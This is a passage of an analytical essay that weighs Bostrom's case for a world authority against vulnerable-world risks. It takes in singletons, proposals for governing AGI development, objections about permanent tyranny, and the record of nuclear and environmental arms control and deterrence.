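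A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. The machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and go almost unnoticed in daily life. Like a liberal state, a singleton can contain many different people and groups pursuing their own goals.

Some singletons would have no government. Bostrom imagines a moral code that requires its followers to favor other followers. Once enough people have adopted it and can tell who complies, outsiders benefit from joining. If the code becomes universal and is detailed enough to coordinate behavior worldwide, the society that follows it is a singleton. A world government, however, would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

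Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He leaves the question open but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than false. One of his reasons is a long trend toward larger organizations, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. Technology could also help a singleton form, since a group with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence might be able to stop anyone else from catching up. However, wider use of cryptography could make a highly centralized singleton harder to form.

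The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of independent states has recently been rising. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Few scholars share Bostrom's expectation. Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state is "inevitable", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes him as something of an outlier. Practically nobody in the debates the entry covers favors building a centralized, coercive world government.

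According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. Any singleton would therefore have the capacity he called for in 2019, although a bad one might not use it to protect anybody. But an institution that could stop arms races and great-power wars, with no say over taxes or borders, would meet the 2019 requirement without being a singleton.

Global governance is closer to a singleton in its need to defeat challengers. An authority that has to restrain a superpower determined to break away must be able to protect its inspectors and any arsenal it keeps. The authority Bostrom described in 2019 would control far fewer things than a singleton, but its power over them would have to be almost as hard to challenge.

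The 2019 paper barely uses the concept of a singleton. The word appears only in the reference list, in the title of Bostrom's earlier essay, which he cites once for benefits of governance and surveillance other than protection from black balls. He does discuss moves toward a "unipolar world order", and the dominant superpower he describes would come close to being a singleton. Still, the singleton hypothesis is a prediction about the course of history, while the 2019 argument gives a reason for wanting certain powers to exist, so a person could accept either one and reject the other.

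### Open Global Investment and the first AGI project

Bostrom later proposed a way to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is much closer to how the world is organized now. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests that one or more corporations should develop AGI under rules set by the government of the country where they are based. People and governments worldwide could buy shares. In his example of a single American company, even rival powers could invest, perhaps up to 20 percent per country, and the United States would promise not to nationalize the company. As a further safeguard, the company's data centers might run only while enough foreign countries kept sending coded approval.

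Bostrom says the present situation already roughly fits this model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #132 Part 2*, is less convinced. Corporations are developing AI, and the shares of at least Google are widely held, but he finds that the strengthened corporate governance and the government framework for responsible development are missing.

Much of Bostrom's case comes from comparing the alternatives. An American government project, modeled on the one that built the atomic bomb, would shut out the 95.8 percent of the world's people who live elsewhere. He also considers an international laboratory like CERN, the European center for particle physics, and a consortium of governments like Intelsat, which built a global satellite network. Other countries might see either as fairer or more legitimate, but both would be slow to set up, and the laboratory would be hard to protect from spies. Neither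 would stop countries from running rival projects unless a binding agreement forbade them, and he thinks it very questionable that the political will for such an agreement exists.

Bostrom's 2025 proposal for open investment does not retract his 2019 argument. In 2019 he asked what would reliably protect civilization from any black ball, and in 2025 he asks which arrangement for developing AGI has a realistic chance of being adopted soon. He presents open investment as a second-best option for the period before full superintelligence, and it is compatible with arms control treaties and other international agreements. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several, but notes that a company with close competitors would find it harder to slow down and test its safeguards.

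By the standard Bostrom set in 2019, open investment is another partial remedy. He writes that the chance to buy shares is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals give up their own projects, though it might make those projects smaller or less urgent. In the two-state game, a stake in a rival's success would, like modest goodwill, remove the motive to attack for gain but not the fear of being attacked first.

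Bostrom says in both papers that international institutions can take decades to build. In 2019 he treated this as a reason to start early, but in 2025, with AGI possibly close, he treats it as a reason to work with existing companies and property law. He also suggests in 2025 that even great powers might consider slowing down and relying on a shared project if the extreme danger of racing became overwhelmingly clear, though he had earlier warned against counting on that kind of late change of heart.

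A world authority might also emerge without anyone planning it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how the first AGI project could become one. Suppose developers can make AI systems reliably follow the goals they are given. The first project then has to decide whom its AGI will ultimately obey, and the obvious answer is the project's own governing board. If AGI quickly improves itself into superintelligence, the board might gain enough advantage to disarm other countries and stop them from building their own superintelligence. The board would then decide whether to hand power back.

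How likely this is depends on how fast the improvement is, how long it lasts and how much of it one project can achieve without outside help. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to reach this position, because its government could take control of it. A single government would be harder to stop, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make computer chips. A coalition of governments that included the whole chip supply chain would be even harder to stop.

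Forethought argues that if the scenario is worth taking seriously, it strengthens the case for a coalition of democratic governments to lead the first project, under a temporary agreement that they would later renegotiate. Forethought holds these views only weakly and does not claim that they are right all things considered, but they conflict with Bostrom's preference for companies. Forethought objects that corporate governance was not designed to control political power, and expects a government to take over a successful private project anyway, in haste and without foreign partners. Bostrom agrees that governments would be tempted to do this, but hopes that influential investors at home and abroad would resist. They disagree mainly about whether property rights would survive once a company's product could determine who ruled the world.

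An authority that arose in this way would have both powers of a singleton, and it would resemble the dominant superpower that Bostrom thought could in theory be enough. But the prospect of such an authority could also create the danger that he wanted a world authority to remove. States have more to fear from losing the race if the winner might rule them. Forethought expects that some might respond by stealing the leader's AI models, cutting corners on safety or launching military strikes. It therefore wants countries outside the project to receive major benefits and credible assurances that their sovereignty is safe. Those countries would have to believe the assurances before they knew what the project could do.

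## Objections to a world authority, and the record of cooperation without one

Countries would have good reason to fear an authority strong enough to disarm them, and Bostrom shares some of that fear. In his 2005 essay on singletons, he worries most that a singleton might turn out bad. States can go bad too, but other states limit the damage. A country with a ruinous economic system may lose people to emigration, fall behind its competitors, pick up foreign technology, suffer an invasion, or face citizens who want reforms that have worked elsewhere. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, and surveillance or mind-control technology might make such a singleton permanent.

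In 2019 Bostrom added that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology or a special interest group might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better system. Because it would be further from ordinary people than national governments are, they might see it as less legitimate, and it might drift from the public interest. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the World Government Research Network in 2017, ranks similar dangers. He thinks a world government would be most likely to stifle diversity and competition, less likely to leave people with nowhere to emigrate, and least likely to become a global despotism, which would be the worst outcome.

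### How long a world tyranny could last

In the first published excerpt from his book chapter on this question (Econlib, 2005), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao, and Hitler lost a war. In asking whether this was luck, Caplan focuses on succession. He argues that a totalitarian state with free rivals must either expose its future leaders to the outside world, which weakens their faith in the system, or fall dangerously behind. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals and so would not face this choice.

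In the second excerpt, on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. He warns people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity that "unification itself is the greater threat". He admits the figure is a guess and says he has never lost a night's sleep over it. The only danger in the book that gives him pause is nuclear war.

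Bostrom could answer that one of Caplan's examples supports him. Other countries ended Hitler's rule by fighting the Second World War, and in a world with a safe first strike, a war like that would devastate civilization. Rival states would then be a much more dangerous protection against tyranny, though they could still offer refuge and a better example. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview for people choosing careers, gives another reason for doubt, arguing that a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, which would take several unlikely steps. But a regime could complete the first step by taking over a world government, so creating one would shorten the path.

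The choice also depends on how bad a lasting tyranny would be compared with devastation. Suppose the chance of devastation without an authority is *P*, and an authority would remove a share *s* of that risk but add a chance *t* of lasting tyranny. If the tyranny would be *k* times as bad as the devastation, the authority is worth having only if

*P* > *kt* / *s*

If *t* is 5 percent, a figure borrowed from Caplan purely for illustration, and *s* is 80 percent, then *P* has to be above about 6 percent when the two outcomes are equally bad, and above about 63 percent when tyranny is ten times as bad. One argument for a high *k* is that Bostrom set the threshold for devastation at a level from which civilization could recover, while a permanent tyranny would by definition never end. Setting the threshold lower makes the vulnerable world hypothesis easier to satisfy, but it also makes a permanent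 authority harder to justify.

Bostrom suggests several ways to reduce the danger. A good singleton could deliberately maintain a variety of societies within it. A surveillance system could require several independent parties to approve its operation and show each official only the information they needed. He also argues that a careful surveillance project begun in a calm period might reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it replaced a more reckless one begun in a crisis. All of this depends on the authority keeping to its original design, but Caplan's argument is about what happens after the founders are gone.

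Bostrom concedes that even a well-meaning authority could make civilization more vulnerable, for example if better global coordination made effective national policing less likely. In a footnote, he describes a special kind of Type-2a vulnerability, in which a group of governments cause the devastation by killing their own people. Today that would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy, but a ruler with a centralized AI police force and robot workers might have less to fear from either. Bostrom notes that such a ruler would often also have less reason to kill people, since the police could keep control without massacres and automation would create plenty of wealth to share.

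### Whose security?

Bostrom says little about these drawbacks because he considers them well known. Hanson objects in his post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that if looking further into the future can reveal new benefits of governance, people should search just as hard for new harms. He also worries that extreme cases make bad policy, because it is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more governance against one that calls for less. Finally, he doubts that individuals and small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and says nobody has shown him data with such a trend. This doubt doesn't affect Type-2a, where states already have the means of destruction.

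A world authority could also do harm while claiming to protect everyone. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, draw on securitization theory, which studies how calling something a threat to survival helps people justify exceptional measures. They argue that whoever defines "humanity" and decides how to protect it gains power, and may pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They point to a long record of violence committed in the name of humanity and civilization. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Emergency powers against a threat can end when the threat does, but powers against a risk could continue indefinitely because some risk will always remain.

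This is a serious problem for Bostrom's suggestion that a dominant superpower might in theory be enough. Such a state would decide for itself when the emergency had begun and what the rest of the world had to accept. Bostrom could reply that powerful states already impose risks on everyone else without asking, as nuclear powers do. An authority with wider membership might restrain those states, but Hobson and Corry would expect its strongest members to shape how it defines security.

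*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024; updated from a 2021 paper) applies a similar criticism to emergency powers. In the United States, the threat of nuclear war helped to justify giving the president alone the power to order a launch. It also greatly increased secrecy, without clearly making the country safer. Cremer and Kemp add that the states, militaries and technology companies that create the worst dangers often also control surveillance. They would prefer to put proposals to citizens' assemblies and to consider banning dangerous technologies outright.

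Cremer and Kemp also describe extreme policing and surveillance as "Bostrom's preferred solution", and other readers have objected that this turns a conditional argument into advocacy. They are right about what Bostrom wrote, since he takes no position on whether such a system would be desirable, all things considered. The other side answers that a proposal can do damage whatever its author intended. Bostrom published his paper in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications. He ended his 2021 article for the general public by telling readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes in those areas might be the only way to stabilize civilization. Cremer and Kemp misdescribe his position, but an aspiring autocrat could still use such statements, as they fear.

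Most of their criticism concerns surveillance inside states, which Bostrom doesn't expect to solve Type-2a problems anyway. But they also cite an older passage in which he considers what to do if a country refuses to join a treaty against nanobots that could destroy the biosphere. He writes that the mere decision to develop them would have to count as aggression, and would justify violating that country's sovereignty. If governments adopted this rule without an authority to apply it, each would have a new reason to expect an attack, and in the two-state game that expectation is what starts a war neither side wants.

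### Restraint without a world state

Some critics of world government agree with Bostrom that the present order is too dangerous. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Bounding Power* (2007), argues that security requires avoiding both anarchy and hierarchy, and that technology has extended this problem to the whole planet. He wants a "mutually restraining world government" that would not be a state.

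In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) explains why he thinks the usual routes to a world state are closed. States have typically formed when one group became strong enough to conquer its neighbors, or when several groups united against an outsider. Deudney argues that nuclear weapons make it necessary to leave anarchy between states, because countries can destroy each other more easily, but also make conquest much harder. Humanity also has no outside enemy to unite against.

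Deudney instead proposes that states bind one another with increasingly authoritative restraints while reducing their nuclear forces and making them slower to use. For example, a global agency might hold part of the launch codes and release it only under agreed conditions. This resembles Buterin's idea of AI chips that stop working without outside signatures.

The two-state game shows how much slower weapons could help. Suppose that each state stores its warheads far from its missiles, so an attack takes weeks to prepare, and that its rival has a chance *v* of noticing in time to secure its own retaliation. If the rival notices, attacking is worth −95 to the attacker, as in the case of secure retaliation. If not, it is worth *g*, as before. On average, attacking a peaceful rival is therefore worth

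(1 − *v*)*g* − 95*v*

Putting this value in place of *g* in the original formula gives the following thresholds.

| Chance that the rival notices | "Safe first strike" (*g* = −10): striking is better above | Gain from attack (*g* = +5): striking is better above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 18% | always better |
| 25% | about 48% | about 33% |
| 50% | about 69% | about 62% |
| 90% | about 93% | about 92% |

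Even unreliable warning helps a lot. If the chance of noticing is above 5 percent, attacking a peaceful rival for gain is no longer worthwhile, and a 50 percent chance removes much of the fear as well. But the states must be able to check that the warheads are in storage, which would be hard with a weapon that is small, quick to build or easy to copy. A state that starts putting its weapons back together in a crisis, even as a precaution, might also frighten its rival into doing the same.

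Bostrom could accept Deudney's scheme, since strong global governance, as Bostrom defines it, doesn't need a central office. But he would ask what happens when a powerful member decides to leave, because the scheme's restraints are reliable only if somebody has the power to stop that member from abandoning them. Deudney is not confident of success either. He once thought the use of a nuclear weapon would shock the world into reform, but by 2016 he feared it might lead to more arms races and further use.

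### How tempting was it to cheat?

The strategist Colin Gray called arms control "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible". Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, quotes the line as typical of those who would rather rely on military strength. If Gray was right, states keep treaties only when they have little reason to cheat, so successful treaties are little evidence of how states would handle a Type-2a vulnerability.

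The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the closest historical test of a world authority. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities. No country could veto the punishment of violators. Most of the scientists who had built the bomb supported such proposals, but Bostrom notes that they had little say by then. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were working, and the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first. Each side would have had to trust the other during the transition, when cheating could have decided the balance of power. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

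The early nuclear arms race had incentives much like those of a Type-2a race, and it supports Bostrom's claim that states fail to cooperate when the stakes are highest. But the Baruch Plan proposed a world authority for one technology, so its failure also shows how hard his remedy would be to achieve. The United States had too few bombs at first for the kind of safe first strike he imagines, and it did not launch a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union during its four-year monopoly.

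Arms control later achieved much more. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now. Deudney attributes much of this reduction to a series of agreements between Washington and Moscow that peaked as the Cold War ended. Cheating would have brought little advantage, because a few hundred hidden warheads would not have protected either country from the other's remaining thousands. The cuts are therefore weak evidence of how arms control would work in the "safe first strike" scenario, where a small advantage could decide who survives.

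For the same reason, the last few hundred warheads would be much harder to give up than the first 50,000. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that Russia, North Korea, Pakistan, Israel and several American allies feel too threatened to consider giving up nuclear deterrence, and that nobody can force them to. Nuclear powers also fear that a rival will try to overthrow their governments, perhaps with new technology that it hopes will let it win without all-out nuclear war. This supports Bostrom's view that voluntary disarmament will fail, but it also means that a world authority could not disarm these states without their consent.

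Many countries that could build nuclear weapons have chosen not to, and several have given up weapons or programs. Deudney counts this as a success for restraint. But some of these countries had an ally's nuclear protection and others had no nuclear-armed enemy, so the temptation to build them was often weaker than it is for the present nuclear powers. A treaty banning nuclear weapons is now in force, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

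The limits on the largest nuclear arsenals have also proved fragile. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and did not resume, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used, so its binding limits ended in February 2026. Deudney blames states for failing to maintain arms control and rejects the conclusion that arms control itself failed. But Bostrom requires cooperation to be reliable, and an agreement that lasts only while relations are good is not reliable.

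Cremer and Kemp offer a more encouraging military example. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention banned the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. But weather modification was never likely to bring anything like a decisive victory, so states gave up little by agreeing to the ban.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how a treaty can change incentives without a world government. It phased out most uses of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Countries that stayed out faced restrictions on trade in the chemicals, and poorer members received money to help them switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. In 2018, scientists detected unexplained emissions of one of the banned chemicals. They traced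 much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

Countries had fairly little temptation to defect from the start. A few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were on the way, and American officials estimated that the cuts would be worth their cost even if the United States acted alone. The problem was closer to Type-2b than Type-2a, since no country could destroy another by cheating first. Bostrom acknowledges that the protocol succeeded, but in a Type-2a case a trade penalty would have to outweigh a government's fear for its survival.

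Countries have faced a stronger temptation under climate agreements, because fossil fuels run through the whole economy and each country gets only a share of the benefit from its own cuts. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011 without penalty. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own targets, and nobody can punish a country that misses its target. The United States has left that agreement twice, most recently in January 2026. Bostrom says the effort against global warming so far does not inspire confidence. Global warming is also a Type-2b problem, and it is easier in at least one respect, because a country that cuts emissions while others cheat loses money but doesn't expose itself to sudden destruction.

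### Whether retaliation is still secure

Where treaties are weakest, states fall back on deterrence, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. According to Defense Priorities' *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence*, the war in Ukraine shows that deterrence still works. Vladimir Putin is brutal and willing to take risks, but he has not attacked any country that the United States has promised to defend. NATO's members have also been careful.

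Nuclear powers' caution depends on the belief that their forces would survive a first attack. In a 2019 footnote, Bostrom wrote that advances in remote sensing, data processing, AI, drones and delivery systems were already threatening deterrence, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order*, from the same year, also warns about better surveillance and more accurate weapons. Defense Priorities disagrees, arguing that technology has not meaningfully changed the political calculations that keep nuclear powers at peace.

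Sanchez's 2026 finding that a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades supports the more optimistic view. The finding is less reassuring for a country that keeps most of its missiles on land, where satellites and drones can search for them. The restraint in Ukraine can't settle the matter either, because leaders on each side still expected the other side to be able to retaliate. A small nuclear power that stopped believing its missiles would survive might fire them early in a crisis, even if its rival could not have found them all.
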